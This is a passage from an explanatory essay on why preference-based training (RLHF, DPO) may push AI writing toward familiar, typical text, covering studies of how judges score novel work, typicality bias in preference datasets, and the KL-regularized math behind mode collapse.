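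Pop music shows a similar pattern. *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?* (Askin and Mauskapf, 2017) found that songs too similar to earlier and current releases were less likely to succeed. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the study covered nearly 27,000 songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100 between 1958 and 2016. The songs that climbed highest resembled other popular songs of the time but differed from them in some ways. The study compared songs on 11 acoustic features, such as key, mode and tempo, according to INSEAD (2017), the business school where Askin teaches. Since every song had already reached the chart, the study can't show how a very strange song would do, but it counts against the idea that popular approval always goes to the most familiar option.

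### How judges score unusual work

A long tail can only influence training if judges recognize the good work in it. The most careful evidence that they don't comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), a study of a grant competition at an American medical school. The team worked with the organizers to collect 150 short research proposals on hormone-related diseases and recruited 142 of the school's researchers to judge them. Each judge scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Much like raters, the judges worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

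A professional librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard medical index, about 12 on average. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's term pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

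The judges' scores for the most novel proposals were also no more spread out than their scores for the others. Boudreau and colleagues therefore ask whether judges can recognize when a novel proposal might turn out extremely well. In the example, if raters gave unusual stories an average of 5 with a standard deviation of only 1, the best of ten would get 6.5, against 7.5 for familiar stories. The tail would be missing from the data, and a more accurate reward model would only match the raters' scores more closely.

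The 2.67-point penalty is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign novelty to proposals. They had to adjust for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, which they could do for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily have been zero. They argue that the adjustments make the estimate more accurate, and adding more didn't change it much. But they accept that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the judges were right to score them lower.

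Journals, by contrast, seem to favour novelty. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) analysed 27,323 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, using a measure of novelty like Uzzi's. The journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. They also accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional, so manuscripts that combined novelty with convention again did best. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. About half of the manuscripts that the journal *Cell* rejected are missing from the data, but a smaller set with the original submissions gave a similar result.

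Part of the explanation may be that the judges were evaluating different things. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which unbiased judges who like surprising ideas still reject them at the proposal stage, because they have reason to doubt such ideas and the author has no results yet to persuade them. A manuscript contains the results. A rater reading a finished joke is like a journal reviewer, because they can judge the joke directly, while a rater comparing two research ideas or business plans is more like a grant judge. If this is right, the bias against novelty should be worse when people ask assistants for ideas than when they ask for finished pieces.

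The third study, Berg's *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire* (2016), asked circus professionals to predict how audiences would react to videos of new acts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the design. The forecasters were 177 performers, 120 managers, 42 people who did both jobs and 150 laypeople. Each watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and estimated what percentage of the public would like each act, share the video or go to the show. Then 13,248 members of the public each watched and rated one video chosen at random, and could also share it or give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

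Performers predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts. Managers did no better than laypeople. According to figures from psychologist Adam Grant's book *Originals*, quoted in Writing for Your Life's *Run It By Your Peers*, managers were 56% more likely than performers to rank a strong, novel act at least five places too low out of ten, and test audiences were 55% more likely.

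Raters, however, say which answer they prefer, as Berg's 13,248 viewers did. The reward model does the forecasting, as the managers did, but it has many recorded reactions to learn from, which they lacked. Raters could still repeat the managers' mistake if they choose what they think users ought to like. Lambert lists whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values as an open question. In a separate laboratory experiment, Berg traced the performers' advantage to divergent thinking, the habit of coming up with many different ideas. Companies might get better judgements of unusual stories by hiring raters who write fiction, although none of these studies tested this.

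### Requests that do not need a hit

A studio can make nine films that fail if the tenth earns enough, but someone who asks an assistant to convert miles to kilometres gains nothing from a small chance of a brilliant answer. The same is true of most requests to fix a bug, translate a letter or explain a bill. The user reads one answer and acts on it, so consistent quality matters more than an occasional excellent answer, and a bad answer can do harm. In the example, a quarter of unusual stories score below 3, compared with about one in a thousand familiar ones. Even in creative work, someone who needs a wedding toast in ten minutes is probably better off with a familiar one.

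The tail becomes valuable when a user can ask for many answers, recognize a good one and easily discard the rest. Examples include naming a company, finding a premise for a novel and looking for a hypothesis to test. A mathematician can use one good idea out of a hundred if checking the other 99 is quick. Because the user selects the answer in these cases, the reward model's inability to spot the best one matters less than whether the assistant still produces it.

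A reward model takes the request into account when it scores an answer, so it could learn that people prefer stranger answers when they are brainstorming. But someone who wants to pick the best of ten answers needs the ten to differ, and scoring answers one at a time doesn't reward variety.

### Why raters miss overuse

Readers can also come to hate a habit that raters were right to like, such as a phrase that is delightful in one story but unbearable by the fiftieth. A rater who judges one story or compares two can't take that repetition into account.

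Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a blog post about taste and AI fiction, argues that bad taste is the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first but that people with long exposure find irritating. It builds on an essay by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist about stories by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nostalgebraist complains that R1 fills its stories with "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that impress a reader immediately. The examples come from R1 and an experimental OpenAI model. In one, a woman finds her shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke". Other habits include pairing something abstract with something concrete, and denying one thing to assert another. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of contrast a great technique in moderation.

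Suppose a showy simile adds 1 point to the first story in which a reader meets it, and 0.3 points less each time after that. From the fifth story on, it makes the story worse, and after eight stories the reader would have been better off never seeing it. But a rater who meets it for the first time always adds the full point, so training will teach the model to use it in every story. It would be best to use the simile in four stories and then stop, but a score for a single story can't reflect that, because the simile's value depends on what the reader has already read.

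The post suggests that RLHF taught the models these tricks because minimally trained raters rewarded whatever sounded literary. That is a guess about how the companies trained them, and the post's other example suggests that the cause may be more general. It quotes a Kenyan writer who is often told that his prose sounds like ChatGPT. He learned English composition for a forty-minute school exam. His teachers told pupils to open with a proverb and had them memorize lists of "wow words", because examiners gave high marks for them. The result was an ornate, uniform style without any reward model, because each pupil had to impress an examiner with one essay.

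Professional raters, unlike those in the simile example, read many outputs and may tire of a repeated trick and start choosing against it. But they can't do this when the same model wrote both answers and used the trick in both. The pop charts and the journals have a partial safeguard, since listeners hear a new song among the year's other songs, and editors choose papers for a whole journal. When raters compare two answers at a time, nobody chooses with the whole set in mind. In the journal study, the preference for novelty came more from editors than from reviewers. At *Cell*, editors accepted the most novel fifth of papers 18.1 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, even after the researchers controlled for the reviewers' recommendations.

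The best reply comes at the end of the same blog post. Easy tricks give pleasure to people who haven't had too much of them, and the author's small daughter gets more joy from a song called "Choo Choo Train" than he remembers ever getting from anything. If artists gave up every trick that experts were tired of, only a few experts could enjoy their work. A superintelligence might find even those experts' favourites crude, but that would be no reason for anyone to stop liking them. So a complaint from someone who reads AI fiction every day doesn't show that the stories are bad for a person who asks for one at bedtime.

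This is a good defence of using the tricks, but a weaker one of using them every time. In the simile example, even a reader who enjoys the first few would prefer the assistant to stop after four. Readers also can't fully control their exposure, because they meet the assistant's usual phrases in emails and articles that other people used it to write.

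## Testing whether the approval signal favours familiar text

Zhang and colleagues claim that people tend to choose the more typical of two answers even when neither is better. They base this on psychological research suggesting that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. If they are right, even a reward model that predicted human choices perfectly would give familiar answers higher scores.

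### Measuring the preference

The test takes three steps:

1. Find pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters considered equally good.
2. Use a base model to calculate how typical each answer is.
3. Estimate how much a difference in typicality changes the chance that raters prefer an answer.

Zhang and colleagues measure typicality as the average log-probability per token, in nats. If one answer scores a nat higher than another, its tokens are on average about 2.7 times as probable. They put this measure into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward scores:

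$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(t_A - t_B)}}$$

Here *t* is an answer's typicality and α is the typicality weight, which is zero if typicality makes no difference. Suppose the "mugged" pun is 0.6 nats per token more typical than the joke about cold brew taking a gap year, and α is 0.57. The formula then predicts that 58% of judgements will favour the pun.

The weight on typicality comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and counted the answer rated more helpful as the winner. They estimated a weight of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer one standard deviation more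 typical than its rival wins about 59% of the time, which is 17 or 19 percentage points more often than the rival, depending on the base model.

They also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness. The weight fell to 0.46 and 0.49, but the gap in wins grew to 28 or 29 points. The gap could grow despite the lower weight because, judging by the odds ratios, differences in typicality are about twice as large in the full set as in the matched pairs. This suggests that typicality is correlated with correctness, and it may be correlated with other kinds of quality too.

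Anyone using the weight to predict the effect of training has to convert it first. The regression uses the average log-probability per token, but in the theory that Zhang and colleagues build on this result, the reward rises with the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total, which makes a large difference to how much narrowing the theory predicts.

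### Other reasons for typical answers to win

A correct answer can still ramble or be hard to follow, and a base model will often assign such an answer a lower probability. If raters mark it down, the regression will show a preference for typical text even though the raters only wanted clear text. HelpSteer's raters also scored coherence and verbosity, so a new analysis could control for both, but the published regression doesn't.

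Length is another possible explanation. Tokens get easier to predict as a text goes on, so a longer answer can look more typical per token. In an extreme case from Nik Khah and Bahreini's *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token, several times the usual figure. They fixed most of the problem by putting the prompt in front of the story, and Zhang and colleagues' measure also takes the prompt into account. But if raters like longer answers, some of the effect of length may remain. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the answers people choose are slightly longer on average than the ones they reject. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that, in every setting tested, models trained with DPO pick up biases that annotators share, such as a liking for length or formatting.

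If typical answers score higher, training will make them more common, whether they score higher because they are familiar or because they are clear. The reason matters a great deal for judging whether this change harms anyone, since people are no worse off without confusing answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the same preference in four more datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five base models. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so they counted how often the preferred answer was the more typical one.

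| Dataset | Who supplied the preferences | How often the preferred answer was more typical |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6–56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8–61.7% |

The reported range is 4 to 12 points above the 50% expected by chance, but the paper's own chart has smaller gaps for TL;DR. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so the lowest TL;DR figure is consistent with no preference. The GPT-4 labels aren't evidence about human psychology, but they are relevant to training because many teams use AI judgements. AI labels don't seem to explain the whole pattern, because the figures are similar for HelpSteer2, whose ratings came from people.

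These figures are weak evidence of bias towards familiar text because the answers were not matched for quality. A base model is trained on a lot of competent writing, so it should usually assign a higher probability to a competent answer than to a bad one, and this alone might explain a rate of 58%. Larger base models generally produced higher rates, which fits either explanation. They may measure familiarity better, but they have also learned more facts and so may assign higher probabilities to accurate answers.

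### Building a cleaner test

A better experiment would deliberately vary how typical the answers are and keep everything else as constant as possible. The two answers in each pair should come from the same writer and be similar in length. One group of people should rate them for accuracy, clarity and coherence, and a different group should say which they prefer. Otherwise a rater's liking for familiar text could affect the quality scores, and matching answers on those scores would hide the bias. Researchers could then give the same pairs to reward models to see whether the models reproduce the human preference, exaggerate it or introduce a different one.

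Separating familiar wording from familiar ideas would also help, because a strange plot can be told in ordinary sentences. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban reworded AI answers to a creativity task to make them less verbose while keeping the core ideas, then scored both versions automatically. This design could be adapted here, since any change in score must come from the wording.

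In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) built 45,400 pairs of images in which the more typical image does not match the prompt. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat but gets the branch wrong. Automatic measures of visual quality gave the two sets of images almost identical scores. Many metrics used to evaluate image models, including reward models, often scored the typical image at least as high as the correct one, while people's judgments followed the prompt more closely. This shows that, at least with images, an automatic scorer can favour typical content more than the people it stands in for do.

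Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to build matched pairs of stories, and their failure shows how hard it is. Their writer was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tried three ways of getting a less predictable story from it:

- Asking for a story with a probability under 10%, much like a prompt that Zhang and colleagues use to increase variety, had no clear effect. If anything, the stories became slightly more predictable, perhaps because the model turned to melodrama about apocalypses and hidden rooms.
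- Raising the temperature to 1.3 worked in 19 of 20 pairs but damaged the writing. In one story, a character discusses a river on a map that has not existed for centuries and then asks how it can be missing from the map.
- Choosing the least predictable of several ordinary stories produced a smaller difference, and two of the four stories that the researchers checked had serious breaks in logic.

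The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. The sample is tiny, and they had picked four of the pairs to be extreme. But their ratings support the main objection to the HelpSteer result, because people had good reasons to prefer the predictable text in these pairs. The researchers suggest using a stronger writer, or human stories that people have already rated for quality.

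### When people are divided

Typicality can act as a tiebreaker only if there are ties, and open-ended requests produce many. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate every answer from 1 to 5. They also collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across the options.

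The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges. Both sets of scores matched the human ratings less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. When all the answers have similar average ratings, there is less variation to predict, so the correlation falls even if the scorer is as accurate as before. For example, if average ratings and the scorer's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.6, the correlation is 0.71. If the ratings vary half as much and the errors stay the same, it falls to 0.45. Averages are also less precise when people disagree, even with 25 raters. The results therefore show that reward models' scores are less informative about human preferences on close calls, but not that the models themselves are less accurate there.

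Jiang and colleagues point out that a reward model may score two answers differently even though people like them equally, and an assistant trained on those scores then learns to favour the higher-scoring one. They didn't test whether that answer is usually the more typical one, but their data would allow it. A researcher could take answers with nearly the same average human rating and regress the reward model's scores on typicality. This would show whether the reward model favours familiar answers more than people do.

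Most training data also has far fewer raters. Jiang and colleagues give three per item as an example. If 55% of all raters would choose one story, a majority of three will choose it only 57% of the time, compared with 69% for a majority of 25. For stories on which raters barely agree, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) calls the majority vote a "fragile artifact" of whoever happened to take part. On close pairs, a reward model therefore learns from labels that are mostly noise. It could still learn a slight preference for typical text if many raters share it, because random disagreements cancel out over thousands of pairs, leaving the shared bias.

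### One model as writer and judge

If preference data teaches models to favour familiar text, they might favour it when judging text as well as when writing it. In their main experiment, Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO, and also through a final RLVR stage for OLMo-2. Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

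The researchers measured how predictable each model's writing was by using the other family's base model to calculate the average surprise per token, which is typicality with the sign reversed. They then gave each judge 200 pairs of stories, all by the other family, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the two possible answers. They presented every pair in both orders and controlled for length. For these comparisons, they measured each story's surprise with the base model of the family that wrote it.

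Before a judge's preferences were relied on, the judge was tested on whether it could distinguish a story from the same words in random order. The table gives the results. The fourth column shows, when the judge was asked which of two stories was better, how many percentage points more likely it was to choose a story for each nat per token by which that story was more predictable than the other.

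| Model | Surprise of its stories | Change from base | Preference for predictable stories | Picks real story over scrambled words: "better" | Same test: "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.92 nats | – | +5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 1.74 | −9.2% | +4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 1.78 | −7.0% | +6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 1.77 | −7.7% | +6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.11 | – | −2.4 | 97% | 88% |
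| Zephyr SFT | 1.58 | −24.9% | −2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 1.60 | −24.0% | −7.6 | 98% | 40% |

The writing became more predictable. For Zephyr, the typical probability the outside model gave each token rose from about 12% before training to 21% after SFT. Nearly all of this change came with SFT, before the models were trained on any ranked pairs. DPO had a further effect that didn't show up in the outside base model's probabilities. Relative to its base model, each family's fully trained model gave the DPO stories higher probability than the SFT stories. Part of this effect came from a general chatbot style, to which the other family's trained model also gave higher probability.

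Training hardly changed how strongly the judges preferred predictable stories. Between the base and final models, OLMo-2's preference grew by about one point per nat, while the preference of Zephyr's judges fell slightly. The stories in an average pair differed by less than half a nat, so on the central estimates no trained judge became even one point more likely to pick the more predictable story. The test used only ten prompts, so the true change could be larger. The researchers put the upper limit at 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differed most.

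Those limits are small compared with the HelpSteer result. When two answers are about evenly matched, a weight of 0.57 changes the chance of winning by 14 percentage points per nat, while training could have added at most about 7 points per nat to these judges' preference. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different texts and base models, but it suggests that the judges did not acquire a bias as large as the one in HelpSteer. Alternatively, the HelpSteer figure might shrink if Zhang and colleagues controlled for length.

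Nik Khah and Bahreini don't claim to know whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories. Each pair compared stories from two different training stages, so a judge that chose the more predictable story might have chosen it for the more polished style of a trained model. When they adjusted for training stage, OLMo-2's preference disappeared or reversed.

Both base models could answer the question "which is more creative?", but no trained model reliably preferred a real story to a scrambled version of it. OLMo-2's trained judges mostly gave the same letter whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, apparently because it treated "creative" as meaning only "unusual". This is the opposite of a preference for familiar text, and it suggests that small models may score creativity unreliably. The researchers' code worded the "better" question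 ungrammatically, as "The more better response is", but both SFT models also passed the check with the grammar corrected.

The study's most important limit is that these judges aren't reward models. Nobody had trained them specifically to predict which stories people would choose, and a much larger model might behave differently. A model trained with DPO also contains an implicit reward, based on how much more probable it makes an answer than the reference model does. The researchers asked the models to state their choices in words, which may not reveal that reward. The result is evidence against the idea that approval training makes a model favour predictable writing in general, but it leaves open whether the score used in training is higher for such writing.

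### Predictable text and AI style

Other studies have found that AI judges do favour predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite work by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges scored text higher than people did when the text was easy for the judges to predict. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five recent AI models. In that study, 115 people and one AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities without knowing who had written them.

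People saw little difference between the human and AI stories, giving them average creativity scores of 3.16 and 3.27, a gap that could easily be chance. The judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. For novelty, the judge's averages were 4.90 for AI stories and 4.20 for human stories, while people's were 3.18 and 3.03. Among the human stories, the judge's scores for surprise had essentially no relation to people's.

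The judge also tended to give lower scores to stories that were harder to predict, even for novelty and originality. People had the same tendency, but it was weak. This looks like the preference that Nik Khah and Bahreini failed to find, but the correlation combines human and AI stories. If AI stories are more predictable and the judge likes them for some other reason, such as their polish or detail, predictability will seem to earn higher scores. Among the AI stories alone, the judge's scores were very slightly higher for the less predictable ones. (They hardly varied, so this is weak evidence too.)

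All but ten of the human raters were native Italian speakers, and raters could choose to read each story in Italian. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, had translated the human-written stories, so raters who read them in Italian were comparing AI prose with AI prose. This may be one reason they saw so little difference.

The two studies can both be right. Tutone and colleagues tested a finished model, which may have had its preference before post-training began. OLMo-2's base model already favoured predictable stories, and post-training barely changed that. The studies also made different comparisons, since Nik Khah and Bahreini used no human stories. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) finds that AI fiction is more predictable than professional work, so a judge that favours AI style will usually choose predictable text, whether or not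 it favours predictability itself.

Rewriting the Reddit stories in an AI style while keeping their plots would help separate the effects of style and plot on the judge's scores. If the judge scored the rewritten stories as highly as the AI stories, its preference would be mainly for style. Training on its scores would then make an assistant's prose more like that of other AI models, but wouldn't necessarily make its plots more familiar.

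## Calculating how far training narrows the output distribution

How far a reward model's scores narrow an assistant's outputs depends on how training turns those scores into probabilities. For RLHF with a KL penalty, a formula gives the distribution that training would reach if it optimized its objective perfectly.

### The distribution that training aims for

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the assistant gives answer *y*, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its score. Training tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty:

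$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^{r(y)/β}, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values of π_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β} don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, *Z*, produces a proper distribution:

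$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The assistant that maximizes the objective is therefore π\*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this type of training pushes the model to match a particular distribution, π\*, rather than simply to find the best answer. If π\* has little variety, better training will not restore that variety.

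### Small leads and equal scores

*Z* cancels out when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model produces the "mugged" pun and the joke about cold brew equally often, and the pun scores 0.1 points higher. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that means 52.5% of judgements favour the pun. Training makes the pun 1.1 times as likely as the other joke at β = 1, 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio exceeds 10⁴³.

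(The size of β only means something relative to the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so values from two projects may not be comparable.)

If two answers have the same score, the exponential equals 1 and they keep the odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is usually the case for correct answers in RLVR, because a program gives them all the same reward. If the reference model reaches the right answer by algebra 99 times for every time it uses a diagram, perfect training will keep the ratio at 99 to 1.

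When two answers differ in both score and starting odds, β determines how much higher the rarer one must score to become as likely as the other. Suppose the reference model produces the pun 100 times as often as the cold brew joke. After training, the two are equally likely if the cold brew joke scores β × log 100 points higher. To do that, it would need to win 99% of judgements against the pun at β = 1, 61% at β = 0.1 and 51% at β = 0.01. A weak penalty therefore reduces diversity, but the outputs don't have to become less novel, because an unusual joke can more easily replace a familiar one if the reward model scores it higher.

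The same formula applies to more than two jokes. Suppose the reference model tells 1,000 coffee jokes equally often, and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A joke one standard deviation above the average would beat an average one only 55% of the time. We can measure the variety left after training as the number of equally likely jokes that would have the same entropy as the trained model's distribution. That number is about 980 at β = 1 and roughly 150 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, a single joke usually has nearly all the probability.

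Researchers disagree about whether to call this collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but a joke with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

### When 60% of people prefer one answer

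Reward models learn from people who disagree, so it matters what happens to the minority's preferences. If a share *p* of judgements favours A over B, the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in scores to the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The ratio then becomes

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell use this result to argue that RLHF and DPO greatly exaggerate majority preferences. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often a perfectly trained model would give answer A if the reference model gave A and B equally often.

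| Share who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Training severely exaggerates clear majorities, but not always narrow ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that even when people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model will use one of them nearly all the time. With a 51% majority, this happens at β = 0.01, but at β = 0.1 the model would still use the less popular word 40% of the time.

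Their geometry example shows how narrowing the output distribution can make a model less likely to solve a problem. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to a type of problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can only be solved with coordinates. At β = 0.1, a model that used both methods equally often before this training would try coordinates in 1.7% of attempts afterward. In ten attempts, it would have a 16% chance of trying them at least once, compared with over 99% if it used them 40% of the time.

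At β = 1 the model reproduces the 60–40 split, but only because the reference model gave both answers equal probability. If the reference model gave A just 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 14% of the time, even though most people prefer it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference matching" for a model that gives each answer in proportion to people's preferences, as recorded by the reward model. They prove that this requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, apart from terms that don't affect the result. The KL penalty provides this only when β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability.

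Real reference models are far from neutral. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write pairs of answers, it usually gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more balanced. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every token. But when they trained a small model with the entropy bonus and no reference model, it stopped producing natural text, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense and the reward model hadn't learned to score them.

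Preference matching is also not always a sensible goal. Xiao and colleagues want it only for prompts that have no single correct answer. Even for those, some disagreement between raters is error, and following the majority removes that noise. Slocum and colleagues make this point about their own training data, in which raters disagreed 37% of the time and much of the disagreement was probably random. The formula does not distinguish a split between two tastes from one caused by careless clicking.

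### Adding a preference for typical text

So far the scores could have favoured anything. Zhang and colleagues add typicality bias by assuming that an answer's score is its true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the reference model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

In the formula for π\*, the exponential turns this logarithm back into a power of the probability:

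$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally useful, training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57, the estimate from HelpSteer, and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7. If the reference model produced two equally good jokes in a ratio of 60 to 40, the ratio after training would be about 94 to 6. A slight preference for typical text could therefore decide between equally useful answers and produce mode collapse.

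However, 0.57 is a weight on the average per token, and Zhang and colleagues don't convert it for use with whole answers. For two answers of *L* tokens each, the power should be 1 + α/(βL), which gives very different results:

| Length of both answers | Power at β = 0.1 | 60 to 40 becomes | Power at β = 0.01 | 60 to 40 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 94 to 6 | 58 | over 99.99 to under 0.01 |
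| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 63 to 37 | 3.85 | 83 to 17 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 61 to 39 | 1.57 | 65 to 35 |

At β = 0.1, the bias has almost no effect on the two 100-token answers. Odds of 60 to 40 over 100 tokens mean the answers differ by only 0.004 nats per token, so they are almost equally typical and raters have no reason to choose between them on typicality. The uncorrected power might suit a request for a random number, but not one for a story.

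The bias can still have a large effect when answers differ more in typicality. For example, half of the reference model's jokes might be conventional and half unusual, with the conventional ones 0.6 nats per token more typical. That gap is about one standard deviation of the differences in HelpSteer. The two groups can have equal total probability if there are many more unusual jokes, each of them rarer. With a typicality weight of 0.57, a conventional joke would win 58% of judgements against an equally good unusual one. At β = 0.1, 97% of a perfectly trained model's jokes would be conventional, regardless of their length.

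If all the jokes within each group are equally typical and equally good, their odds relative to each other don't change, so the model would still tell many different conventional jokes. After the correction, the theory therefore poorly explains why an assistant repeats one long answer, but it still predicts a strong shift towards conventional writing, which would be a loss of novelty.

This prediction depends on the estimate of 0.57, which may partly reflect clarity or length. The formula also uses the reference model to measure typicality, while the estimate comes from separate base models. In RLHF, the reference model has usually already been through SFT, so it may assign different probabilities than a base model would.

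### Changing the penalty

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of diversity, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximizing the average reward and argues that the penalty merely opposes the collapse. The second account is a better description of where the pressure comes from. Without any penalty, a model trained perfectly on a 51–49 split would give the more popular answer every time. Slocum and colleagues' objection is really that one number controls two things. The penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable, and β sets the weight of both. Developers can't use it to ask for more variety without also keeping the model closer to its starting point. (Some newer methods change the objective to separate the two.)

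Raising β keeps the model closer to its starting point but can reduce accuracy. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that, in a test on mathematics problems, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. This helps explain why developers often choose a small β despite its effect on diversity.

Another idea is to reverse the direction of the penalty. The standard version, called reverse KL, penalizes the assistant for giving answers that the reference model considers unlikely. Forward KL penalizes it for neglecting answers that the reference model would give:

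$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual intuition that reverse KL is "mode seeking", so a model can settle on one type of answer and ignore the others, while forward KL covers all of them. This intuition suggests that a forward KL penalty might preserve variety.

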